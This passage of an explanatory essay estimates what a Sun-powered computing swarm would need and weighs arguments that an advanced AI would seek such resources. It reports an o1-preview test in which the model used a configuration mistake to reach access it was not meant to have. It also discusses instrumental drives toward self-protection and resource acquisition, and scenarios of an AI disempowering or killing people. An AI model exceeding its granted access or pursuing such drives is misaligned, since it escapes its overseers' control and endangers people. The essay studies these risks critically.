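Garrett answers that one sheet can do both jobs. Leave a thin sheet facing the Sun, and it warms until it radiates as much power as it absorbs. With sunlight of F watts per square metre falling on one side and heat leaving from both, its temperature satisfies

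F = 2σ(T⁴ − T₀⁴)

where T₀ is the 2.7 K of the microwave background. Now suppose the sheet also powers a computer. The sunlight it absorbs still ends up as heat, with some of it passing through the computer first. The amount of heat is the same, so the sheet can get rid of it at the same temperature without any extra radiator. The areas needed to collect the power and to radiate it are therefore equal at every distance from the star.

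Such a sheet would be at about 331 K at Earth's distance from the Sun and about 14 K at 550 au. Sunlight at 550 au is weak but still has the spectrum of a 5,800 K source, so the Carnot efficiency there is above 99.7 per cent.

This removes the need for a separate collector, but each watt still requires more than 200 square metres of sheet at 550 au, compared with about 7 square centimetres at Earth. Garrett also assumes that the sheet emits heat as efficiently as it absorbs sunlight. At 14 K that heat has wavelengths of around 200 micrometres, and a thin film that emitted poorly at those wavelengths would be warmer than he calculates. A real solar cell would also have to work efficiently in very faint light.

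### How many human brains?

Numbers such as 10⁴⁷ erasures per second are hard to picture, so writers often express them as a number of human brains. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of estimating the computing needed to match the brain's performance on tasks. He wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts. One method estimated the computing needed to reproduce how neurons signal and learn, at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to match the brain's task performance.

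The two Landauer rows in the table are based on an assumed 1,000 erasures per floating-point operation, the rough figure used earlier for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, a brain's worth of computing takes 10¹⁸ erasures per second. The first two rows are based on the 16-bit efficiencies of actual and projected chips, and on solar panels in the swarm that turn an assumed 30 per cent of sunlight into electricity.

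| Computers around the Sun | Power per brain equivalent | Brain equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin chips | 450 W | 3 × 10²³ |
| Chips at the CMOS limit | 3.4 W | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Landauer limit, 300 K | 2 milliwatts | 1.7 × 10²⁹ |
| Landauer limit, 12 K | 0.09 milliwatts | 4.4 × 10³⁰ |

Even with the chips of 2026, a complete swarm would have as much computing power as the brains of about 30 trillion times the present human population. At the Landauer limit and 300 K, the multiple rises to about 2 × 10¹⁹, thousands of times more than Bradbury estimated. These figures compare only computing power, and don't show that anyone knows how to write a program that does what a brain does, or that such a program would be conscious.

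Uncertainty about the brain could shift every row by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. The assumed number of erasures per operation, which affects only the two Landauer rows, could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. Together, these uncertainties put the estimate at 300 K between about 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10³² brain equivalents. Reversible logic could raise it further. If it cut erasures to one per floating-point operation, the central estimate at 300 K would rise a thousandfold.

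## How much material would it take, and how quickly could it be assembled?

A swarm of computers powered by all of the Sun's light would need thin film to collect the light and shed the heat. The film could weigh little if it ran warm. The computers would weigh far more and, if built to present-day standards, would use up several planets the size of Mercury.

### The mass of the film

A flat sheet at temperature T, radiating from both faces, needs an area of P/2σT⁴ to get rid of a power P. Multiplying that by the sheet's areal density s, its mass per square metre, gives the mass:

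M = Ps/2σT⁴

Garrett uses this formula, with a small correction for the microwave background, to calculate how massive his cold haloes would be. He assumes that s is 5 grams per square metre, about a sixteenth of the weight of printer paper. The table compares his masses at 12 K with those for the same film at 300 K.

| Power | Film at 12 K | Film at 300 K |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's energy use, 2 × 10¹³ W | 4 × 10¹³ kg, a fifth of Halley's comet | 1.1 × 10⁸ kg, or 110,000 tonnes |
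| A halo detectable from 33 light years away, 7 × 10¹⁹ W | 1.5 × 10²⁰ kg, a fifth of Ceres, the largest asteroid | 4 × 10¹⁴ kg |
| All the light of an M5 dwarf, 5.7 × 10²³ W | 1.2 × 10²⁴ kg, a fifth of the Earth | 3 × 10¹⁸ kg |
| All the light of the Sun, 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 8 × 10²⁶ kg, 0.4 of Jupiter | 2 × 10²¹ kg, about two Ceres masses |

The two columns differ by a factor of about 390,000, as the radiating areas did in the last section. The last row shows only half the required mass because, as Garrett notes, a complete swarm can radiate only outward. The full mass is 4 × 10²¹ kilograms at 300 K and most of Jupiter's mass at 12 K.

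Everything in the table is proportional to s. Garrett points out that solar-sail membranes already weigh between 1 and 10 grams per square metre, but that figure excludes the supporting structure, and a sail doesn't generate electricity. At 600 grams per square metre, the highest possible average for the panels and radiators of SpaceX's satellites, the complete swarm at 300 K would weigh 5 × 10²³ kilograms, one and a half times as much as Mercury. Wright's example, a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun, would have roughly the mass of the Earth.

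Sunlight also limits how light the film can be, because it pushes on the panels. At 5 grams per square metre, the push cancels 15 per cent of the Sun's gravity. Film lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre would drift out of the solar system if released from an object in a circular orbit. Below about 0.8 grams, the push is stronger than gravity and no orbit is possible. Better materials could therefore make Garrett's film only three to six times lighter. Any computers attached to the film would add mass, which would help keep it in orbit.

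### The mass of the computers

At 126 watts per kilogram, Vera Rubin cabinets that used the Sun's entire output would weigh 3 × 10²⁴ kilograms, half the mass of the Earth and nine times that of Mercury. If the panels turn 30 per cent of the sunlight into electricity, as the last section assumed, the cabinets would still weigh 9 × 10²³ kilograms, which is nearly three times the mass of Mercury and more than 200 times the mass of the film at 300 K.

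A cabinet designed for space could leave out much of its frame and plumbing, so the real figure might be several times lower. But more efficient chips would raise it. Chips at the CMOS limit would use about 240 times less energy per 4-bit operation than Rubin. If each kilogram of hardware still performed the same number of operations per second, it would draw only half a watt, and using all of the swarm's electricity would take 240 times as much hardware, or about 2 × 10²⁶ kg (36 Earths). The last section's estimates of up to 10³⁰ human brains were based only on energy. Reaching them would also require each kilogram to become enormously faster, but the reversible designs that save the most energy do so partly by running slowly.

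Material could therefore run out while most of the sunlight is still unused. If half of Mercury were turned into today's cabinets, they would perform about 3 × 10³⁷ 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to about 3 × 10²² brains at Carlsmith's central figure. They would use about a sixth of the electricity that a complete swarm could supply.

### Where the material is

Most of the masses and lifting energies in the table come from *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (Harry, 2026), a study of very large engineering projects. The third column gives the energy needed to lift one kilogram from each body's surface out of its gravity.

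| Source | Mass | Energy per kilogram | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 2 × 10²¹ kg | almost none | rock and metal |
| The Moon | 7 × 10²² kg | 3 MJ | rock |
| Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune | 0.6–1 × 10²³ kg | almost none | ice and rock |
| Mercury | 3.3 × 10²³ kg | 9 MJ | iron and rock |
| Jupiter's moons | 4 × 10²³ kg | about 3 MJ | ice and rock |
| Mars | 6 × 10²³ kg | 13 MJ | rock and iron |
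| Venus and Earth together | 1.1 × 10²⁵ kg | 54–63 MJ | rock and iron |
| Jupiter | 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg | 1,800 MJ | hydrogen and helium |

A complete film at 300 K would take about twice the mass of the asteroid belt, or 6 per cent of the Moon's mass. The film at 12 K is out of reach because, even counted as a sparse swarm, it would have about 65 times the mass of all the rocky planets, moons and asteroids combined. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which can't be made into solar panels. Extracting its heavier elements would mean lifting or sifting a great deal of gas, and each kilogram would take 200 times as much energy to lift as a kilogram from Mercury.

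The Sun contains more heavy elements than all the planets combined. Harry considers slowing the Sun's ageing by heating its surface with 1 per cent of its own light, which would drive off 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of gas a year. Between 1 and 2 per cent of that gas would be heavier than helium, so collecting enough for the 12 K film would take around a billion years.

A planet with enough total mass may also have too little of a particular element. Business Today's *Kardashev's Curse?* reports an estimate by the physicist Ian Marius Peters that a partial swarm beyond Mars would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. Mercury is about 30 per cent silicate rock, and less than half of that rock is silicon, so all of it would supply at most about a third of the silicon Peters estimates. The silicon for panels of ordinary thickness would have to come from Mars, Venus or Earth.

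*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, a forum essay, raises the same difficulty for machines that copy themselves. The inner planets consist mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, with only traces of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. The icy moons have thick crusts of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. A machine designed for one place could not copy itself in the other, and even on a single planet it might be surrounded by nearly pure silica. Commenters replied that a machine could carry several designs. The essay answers that somebody still has to move materials around, and that a planet with roads, trucks and factories has little need for microscopic robots.

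### Taking Mercury apart

Mercury has been the favourite source of material since Bradbury's day because it is close to the Sun, rich in metal and fairly easy to lift material from. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the best-known calculation of how long the work would take. Armstrong and Sandberg, then researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to power the launch of probes to other galaxies. The details are in a preprint from March 2013. According to commenters on the forum LessWrong, the published article shortens the section on launching to one paragraph.

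Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, about 80 minutes of the Sun's output. That much power isn't available at the start, so the plan is to build collectors from the first material lifted, use their power to lift more, and repeat.

The first power source is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which intercepts about 9 gigawatts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this energy survives collection, conversion and transmission, leaving 3 gigawatts. A tenth of that powers the launchers, probably electromagnetic tracks that fling material into space. The rest goes to breaking chemical bonds, refining and waste. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes 9 megajoules, so 0.3 gigawatts lifts about a million tonnes a year.

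Half of the lifted material is suitable for collectors. Spreading half of Mercury over a sphere at the radius of its orbit gives 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. At that density, the first square kilometre of panels yields about 137 square kilometres of new collectors for each year it runs. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years to process the material and move it into the right orbit before the new collectors start work.

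Growth therefore comes in five-year waves at first, which gradually merge into a smooth exponential. In the preprint, Mercury is completely dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass leaves in the last four years. Calculating directly from the assumptions above gives about 35 years. The gap matters little, since doubling the share of energy used for lifting would close it.

The five-year delay matters much more. Each collector would take under three days to collect as much energy as was used to make it, but the project would then wait years for the next batch. Cutting the delay to one year would reduce the total from 35 years to about ten. Armstrong and Sandberg consider the argument robust because most of the details have little effect on the result. They call the method exploratory engineering, Drexler's term, and assume that people will eventually automate any task a person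 can do, including building factories.

The finished swarm would only collect power. By the formula in the last section, a complete swarm at Mercury's distance would run at about 630 K, which is too hot for silicon chips, so the collectors would have to beam their power to cooler computers farther out. Building those computers would take additional material.

### Mercury would melt

Because the swarm grows exponentially, it would produce nearly all of its power near the end of construction, and in the calculation most of that power goes to Mercury. In the last months, the planet would receive close to 10²⁴ watts. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, only a tenth of this would go into lifting material, and most of the rest would end up as heat.

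If 10²⁴ watts turned into heat at the surface, each of Mercury's 7.5 × 10¹³ square metres would have to radiate 13 gigawatts. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the surface would be at about 22,000 K, nearly four times as hot as the surface of the Sun. The blog essay *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* notes that Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000 K and boil at around 3,000 K. The most heat-resistant material it lists, a carbide of tantalum and hafnium, melts at about 4,000 K. The launchers and power receivers would therefore melt or vaporise long before the planet was fully disassembled.

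The plan fails because the hardware would melt, but the second law of thermodynamics allows it. Some critics argued otherwise, because heat from the Sun cannot make anything hotter than the Sun. That limit applies to mirrors, which could deliver at most about 5 × 10²¹ watts to Mercury's surface, but not to electricity or microwaves. A collector that makes electricity satisfies the second law by releasing waste heat into space, so the electricity can run an arc lamp or a launcher at any temperature the hardware can stand.

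The machinery could survive if the builders limited the power to what the surface can radiate. Growth would stop being exponential after about two decades, and work would then continue at a constant rate. The total time would depend on the temperature the equipment could withstand and the share of energy that became heat.

| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate | Years if a tenth of the energy does the lifting | Years if half does | Years if 99% does |
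|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4 × 10¹⁸ W | 120,000 | 13,000 | 140 |
| 2,000 K | 7 × 10¹⁹ W | 7,600 | 840 | 9 |
| 3,000 K | 3 × 10²⁰ W | 1,500 | 170 | 2 |
| 4,000 K | 1 × 10²¹ W | 470 | 53 | 6 months |

These times are in addition to the two decades of growth. They are also based on a constant surface area for Mercury, and accounting for the planet's shrinking makes each of them two-thirds longer. The blog essay assumes that half the energy goes into lifting material and concludes that the job would take decades to millennia longer than 31 years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume only one-tenth, which would make it take even longer. However, they also describe refining the material in orbit, which would keep much of the heat away from the planet.

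The last column is optimistic because the launchers would not be the only source of heat. To achieve it, receivers on the ground would also have to lose less than 1 per cent of the beamed power, and excavators would have to break up the rock with almost no energy. The planet could not store the heat. At 10 per cent efficiency, the waste heat would be enough to warm all of Mercury by about 100,000 K, and it would not spread evenly because heat moves only about 25 metres through rock in a decade. Launching the rock while it was still hot would carry away perhaps 1 megajoule per kilogram of the roughly 80 that would need to be removed.

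One suggestion in the blog essay is to throw material only a few hundred metres up, where a heavy metal scoop in orbit would catch it. About half the energy would become heat, but that heat would be in the scoop, which could cool down in space. Nobody has worked out how large the scoop would have to be to survive the collision.

A simpler remedy is to use much less of Mercury. A film of 5 grams per square metre covering the whole sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun would weigh 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms, less than a thousandth of the planet. With Mercury's surface at 1,000 K, lifting that much material would take about 130 years at 10 per cent efficiency or 14 years at 50 per cent. Even with Harry's much thicker foil of half a millimetre of metal, capturing 1 per cent of the Sun's light would take only 0.7 per cent of Mercury.

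One of the two Oxford researchers gave much the same reply to critics online. He had come to prefer very light foil, which would use only the largest asteroids and leave Mercury intact, and he thought mining in many places at once would make cooling easier. He admitted waste heat was not a trivial problem, but he worried more about how to decide how many of each machine to build at each stage.

This makes it plausible again to build a collecting swarm within decades, provided that self-copying factories exist and the film is as thin as Garrett supposes. It does not do the same for a complete swarm of computers, because at today's power per kilogram the computers would still require several times the mass of Mercury. The extra material would have to come from larger planets, where stronger gravity would bring back the heat problem.

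### How fast could automated industry double?

Going from humanity's 2 × 10¹³ watts to the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts takes 44 doublings. If industry doubled every year, that would take 44 years. The world's energy supply has recently doubled about every 32 years, and at that rate it would take about 1,400 years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how far automation could speed this up. Damon Binder is a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. He starts from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore used by aluminium smelters. He then replaces the human workers in the model with robots and computers, which those industries also produce. Using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, he calculates the fastest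 rate at which all the industries could grow together using only their own output.

An economy that could manufacture its own workers would double about every year, or in somewhat under two years with construction delays. At present, extra factories are of little use without extra people to staff them, so most output goes to consumption and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its workers could reinvest nearly everything. If it reinvested only half, it would still double every 20 months. If it reinvested nearly everything but ran on today's solar panels, it would take nearly two years to double.

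These are maximum rates for an economy that is already automated. Today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them, so Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years and the second two. He also assumes that AI can do all human work, including manual work, and that governments allow the build-out.

Electricity is the slowest part of the solar-powered version, because a present-day solar farm takes more than a year to produce as much energy as its construction used. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how short that time could become. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day produces as much energy as it took to make in ten days. An economy running on such panels cannot grow faster than about 10 per cent a day, however cheap everything else becomes.

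Most of a solar panel's mass protects it from 25 years of weather. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only about a year, so Binder's version is a light-absorbing layer less than a micrometre thick between protective plastic films. The energy payback time, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, falls to about ten days. He then adds the energy used to build smelters, factories and trucks, which matters in a fast-growing economy because most of the equipment is new and has had little time to make up for that energy. This gives a doubling time of 16 days, or up to about a month if materials spend many days in transit between plants.

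The calculation covers energy only. Binder thinks that mining and smelting are unlikely to cause much delay, but that robots, vehicles and chips could, because they depend on long supply chains that are harder to analyse from first principles. His panels also need perovskite, which manufacturers have not yet used on this scale. Known reserves of the iodine and caesium in it would run short at around 100 terawatts, five times humanity's present energy use.

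Others have proposed equally short doubling times in less detail. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes growth in stages, from people working under an AI's direction to robot factories and then nanotechnology, with physical labour eventually doubling in days or weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that fruit flies already reproduce that fast. Fruit flies show that matter can copy itself in days, but they are poor evidence about factories, which have to produce steel, motors and processors as well as copies of themselves.

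On Earth, such growth would soon reach the heat limit. Six doublings would raise energy use to about sixty times humanity's, the 1 per cent budget from earlier. The other 38 doublings would have to happen in space, where Binder's tables and transport times do not apply. Moving material from one planet's orbit to another's takes months or years, and as the Mercury calculation shows, a long delay slows growth even when energy is plentiful.

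### Factories beyond Earth

The most detailed plan for starting such an industry is *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), which models a colony of robots on the Moon that begins with crude equipment and improves it over about 20 years. People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely. In the cheapest version, rockets land 12 tonnes of equipment, and the colony ends with 156 tonnes of machinery and 60 humanoid robots. If rockets land 41 tonnes and the colony manufactures faster, it ends with 40,000 tonnes and as many as 100,000 robots. In that version the mass grows roughly a thousandfold, or ten doublings at about two years each.

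Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, revisited the plan in November in *Import AI 480* (Clark 2026). He estimates that Starship could deliver the 12 to 41 tonnes for $1.5 billion to $4.2 billion at list prices, including the extra flights to refuel it in orbit. He also describes the six generations of equipment. The first makes gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics and solar cells. Plastics and rubber follow, then more advanced materials and large-scale production, and only the sixth makes all of its own electronics. The colony would in effect repeat Earth's industrial history, starting with machines like those of the 1700s.

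Electronics come last because they are the hardest part to make locally and the easiest to ship. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) warns that a factory can produce 99 per cent of its own mass and still depend on Earth for the remaining 1 per cent, such as chips, seals and catalysts. A lunar base could tolerate this, but a Dyson swarm could not, because 1 per cent of even the thinnest film at Mercury's distance is 2 × 10¹⁵ tonnes. At the million tonnes a year that SpaceX hopes to launch, delivering it would take two billion years. Exponential growth on the scale of a planet therefore requires factories that make everything, including the machines that make chips.

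Repairs add to the difficulty. If n machines each fail at a rate λ, and a replacement takes a time T to arrive, an average of nλT failures will occur during the wait. A hundred machines that each fail once in ten years need about 20 spares if parts take two years to come from Earth, but only about one if a local workshop can fix the machines in five weeks. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* concludes that faster local repair can save far more spares than modest gains in reliability.

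Designers of self-replicating machines have responded by keeping them simple. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes a 20-tonne lunar factory module that would recycle its chemical reagents and draw 2 megawatts, which a square of solar panels 100 metres on a side could supply. The design uses nuclear fission instead, with fuel from lunar resources, because the lunar night lasts two weeks. To copy itself fully, the module would also need material from asteroids, because the Moon lacks some of the ingredients. A swarm built for computing would eventually have to make computer chips, which are among the most complex products made. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* suggests that replication is "harder than arithmetic suggests" and asks anyone who disagrees to supply a flowsheet, the diagram engineers use to show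 how a plant turns ore into products.

Very few people have tried to estimate how long such projects would take. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho complain in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult it would be to build a Dyson sphere or nanotechnology. They want researchers to define a technology precisely, state how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and then estimate how long they would need to build it. They praise Armstrong and Sandberg for working through the physics, but the Mercury paper doesn't cover who designs the factories or how long that takes.

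Binder's work on energy was the only public example of the full method they could think of. According to a forum note introducing Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little indication of how likely it is. The analyses also concern solar farms on Earth, where builders can rely on roads, air and a century of industrial experience. There is still no comparable estimate for the 38 doublings that would have to take place in space.

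## Why would an advanced AI want more than Earth can supply?

A computer powered by the whole Sun will exist only if some person, company or AI wants one enough to build it. Many researchers on AI risk expect a capable enough AI to want one whatever its purpose, because energy and computing power help with almost any aim. They call such things instrumental goals, meaning things an agent seeks for the sake of something else. Their argument has five premises:

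1. The AI has at least one aim that more computing would keep serving, however much it already had.
2. Computing takes energy and matter.
3. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.
4. Going out into space costs little compared with the gain.
5. Nothing stops the AI, whether its makers, its rivals or its own other aims.

We know from physics that computing needs energy and matter, and that Earth receives very little of the Sun's light. Whether an advanced AI would want more than Earth can supply depends on its motives, and whether anything would stop it depends mostly on how powerful it is relative to whatever opposes it. Whether expanding would be worth the resources it takes is partly an engineering question, but the size of the gain depends on the AI's aims.

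Rational Animations, a video channel that adapted a paper by Armstrong and Sandberg, reports that a finished swarm could launch probes to every reachable galaxy with six hours of the Sun's output. That figure assumes the part of each probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams. With a 500-ton replicator, based on a NASA design for a lunar factory, the launches would need hundreds of years of the Sun's output. Neither figure includes the work of inventing the machines. Epoch AI defends such early calculations by pointing out that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, but it acknowledges that it chose successful examples.

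### Where the argument comes from

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro first stated the argument in full in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argued that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, acquire resources and use them efficiently. By a "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless the designers counteract it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website, Self-Aware Systems, argues that AI systems will want to explore space because most resources are there, and to reach each region before anyone else. It adds that if others already hold the resources, the systems will have a motive to get them by trade, manipulation, theft or murder.

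The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012 and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. According to John Danaher's summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, such an AI could have almost any final goal, but some sub-goals help with so many final goals that very different AIs would "converge" on them.

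Bostrom's case for leaving Earth depends on probes that can copy themselves. The AI would need to build and launch only one, and its copies would carry out the rest of the expansion, which could then be worthwhile even if each new star added little. An AI that cared only about its home planet could still use distant stars to power computers that planned for the planet, or to build defences around it. Bostrom limited the claim to an AI with no serious rivals and very good technology. If probes take too many resources to build and launch, expansion may not be worthwhile, and an AI that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

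Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of Yudkowsky's group, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book's large online supplement deals with many of the objections below.

### Proving theorems and heating a building

Suppose an AI wants to prove as many theorems as possible. There is no end to the theorems it could prove, so more computing would always help. If each proof takes about the same amount of computing, a complete swarm would prove theorems 300 billion times as fast as computers on Earth limited to the 1 per cent heat budget. That gain is large enough to justify a very large project. Waiting would not help, because sunlight that escapes today cannot power a proof later. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, similarly suggested that a machine trying to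 prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem connected with prime numbers, might turn the Earth into supercomputers.

The benefit of extra computing depends on the AI's exact goal, though. Suppose it instead wants to search by brute force through the longest proofs it can, with ten possible choices at each step. Each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so 300 billion times as much computing adds only about 11 steps. Whether those steps are worth dismantling a planet depends on how much the AI values a slightly longer proof.

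Suppose an AI has to keep one building at 20 °C. It needs a thermometer, a heater, a cooler and a few kilowatts of power, and a very cheap chip can do the calculations. More computing would soon stop helping, so the argument for expansion appears to fail at the first premise. The argument might still apply if the AI has to maintain that temperature forever, because the Sun will eventually make Earth too hot, but that is about a billion years away.

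Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest goal could keep using resources. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could finish them and then use spare resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the AI would keep going as long as it had nothing better to do. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that wants only to paint one car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red and building defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

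This reply depends heavily on the AI seeing no downside to using more resources. Suppose each thermometer in the building has a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others. The chance that two both fail is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that ten all fail is 1 in 10²⁰. If the AI sees no downside to adding thermometers, it gains something from every extra one. But if it counts each as a loss one ten-millionth as bad as losing control of the temperature, it should stop at four, because a fifth lowers the risk by only about 1 in 100 million. More thermometers also don't protect against shared causes of error, such as a mistake in the AI's own program. The AI might look for those instead, but it isn't obvious that planets full of hardware would help find them.

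Another remedy is to have the AI accept any plan with a high enough chance of success, such as at least 99.99 per cent. The AI could then stop at a handful of thermometers, but the rule would also let it conquer the solar system if that plan met the threshold. Yudkowsky points out that such an AI might even build another AI that doesn't stop at good enough, because that plan would meet the threshold too. Telling the AI to maximize its chance of success would be worse, because that would bring back the endless checking.

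The supplement argues more broadly that an AI will probably have many different aims, and that one insatiable aim is enough to make it want everything. People, for example, stop wanting more oxygen once they can breathe, but many would keep improving the world for as long as it was easy. A weakness of this argument is that an AI with many aims might also have one that opposes expansion, such as a dislike of causing damage. The more aims an AI has, the more likely it is to have both kinds, and nobody knows which would determine what it does.

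### Deadlines and impatience

An AI with a deadline has little use for distant resources. If its task is to prove a theorem by Friday, a swarm that takes 35 years to build would not help. Most of the work people now give AI systems has a similar time limit.

An impatient AI, which values later results less, may still want the swarm. Suppose it halves the value of computing for every year it has to wait. After 35 years, each unit of computing is worth about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of what it would be worth now. But the swarm has 300 billion times the power of Earth's heat budget, so it would still be about nine times better, not counting the resources needed to build it. If the builders had to work slowly to keep their machinery on Mercury from melting, the extra decades or centuries would eliminate the gain.

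Bostrom answers that impatience never makes expansion stop, because an impatient AI gives less weight now to the resources future probes will use, as well as to what they will gain. This argument holds if a probe brings benefits soon after launch. The nearest star is 4.25 light years away, so a mildly impatient AI might well go there. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, and a discount of only 1 per cent per century would shrink the value of reaching it by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. Even slight impatience could therefore limit an AI to nearby stars, but Earth would still be within its reach.

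### Do most goals lead to seeking resources?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's thesis with decision theory in his paper *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagined an AI, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random, and asked which choices she would tend to make. If her desires are equally likely to favour either of two options, she is no more likely to choose the one that brings resources. Gallow concluded that we should not think it more likely than not that Sia's choices would promote her survival, improve her mind or gain her resources. He did find that she would be more likely to make choices that leave more options open later.

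A critic on LessWrong replied that Gallow's models leave out the actions the thesis is about, which are those that put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. In a single choice between two outcomes, the agent has no later choices to prepare for. The tilt that Gallow did find can be strong when there are later choices. If one action leads to a single outcome and another lets Sia choose later among three, then with random desires she will prefer the second action three times out of four, because that is how often her favourite of the four outcomes will be among the three.

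However, having more options is not quite the same as having more resources. Building a swarm opens up many possibilities but destroys Mercury, so an AI that wanted Mercury intact would oppose it. Developers also shape an AI's aims rather than choosing them at random. They train it on human writing and reward it for being useful, which might make it more or less grasping than Sia. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, argues that a tendency to seek power is not enough to create the danger, which requires an AI that seeks power to the point of disempowering humanity.

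Drexler, who designed the rod-logic computer, objects to the comparison with living things. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he argues that evolution selected animals for survival, while developers select AI systems for doing tasks well. In his view, the resulting systems apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, and intelligence does not give them goals of their own. This describes chatbots well, but it is less reassuring about an AI told to pursue a large, open-ended goal, because resources would help with that goal wherever it came from.

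Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies will not settle for undemanding AI, because customers do not want a lazy assistant and a company that sold one would lose to competitors (*Can we just make it lazy?*). According to *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, training an AI to give up early would also produce only a "surface patch", and they doubt it would last in a system that people had pushed until it could cure cancer.

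Yudkowsky's evidence is a 2024 test in which OpenAI checked whether its o1-preview model could break into computers. A bug kept the target machine from starting. The model scanned the network and found that a configuration mistake gave it access to the software running the test machines. It then started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret it was supposed to steal.

The model did acquire access it was not meant to have, because the access helped with its task, and it used that access only to finish the task. This was a single episode with no comparison group. It is reasonable evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but weak evidence that an AI would stockpile resources it had no immediate use for. A Lawfare review calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims,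 whether an AI with the wrong aims could defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

### How expansion could kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would kill people by using up what they need to live, such as the biosphere, which it could burn for energy. By his rough recollection, burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on it in a day. Ten days of all the sunlight Earth absorbs is only about 10²³ joules, however, which the Sun gives off in 0.3 milliseconds, so living things could matter as fuel only early on, before the AI had a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Soares replies that the AI can take both the biosphere's energy and the Sun's if each is worth more than the effort of collecting it.

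Earth makes up about half the mass of the rocky planets, and a complete swarm of computers built to present-day standards would need several times the mass of Mercury. If an AI were short of rock, leaving Earth alone could mean giving up half of the rock that is easiest to get. People who say that a large solar system gives an AI no reason to touch Earth are usually thinking of sunlight or asteroids, not the rock in planets.

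Soares also expects the biosphere to freeze when the AI's swarm surrounds the Sun, but that would happen only if the swarm sent its heat away from Earth or used much of its power to launch probes. If a swarm at Mercury's distance radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions, Earth would still receive about 1,361 watts per square metre, but as infrared from a surface at about 630 K. Plants cannot grow on infrared, so the food supply would collapse even if the planet stayed warm.

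The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, thought that ordinary industrial damage to the climate was both more likely and more important than a Dyson sphere. Energy use would have to double only about six times to go from the 1 per cent heat budget to the point where Earth might lose its oceans. That would take about six years if industry doubled annually, or a little over three months at Binder's fastest rate.

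An AI might also harm people because they could threaten it. A society that has built one superintelligence could build another, and Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to remove people than to guard against that forever. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, disagreed. He argued that several AI guards for every person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Christiano was more worried about weak AIs, which might kill people to win a conflict, and about several AIs racing one another. If an AI in a race waited a few days, it could lose most of what it stood to gain, while an AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing.

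### Would an AI spare Earth a little sunlight?

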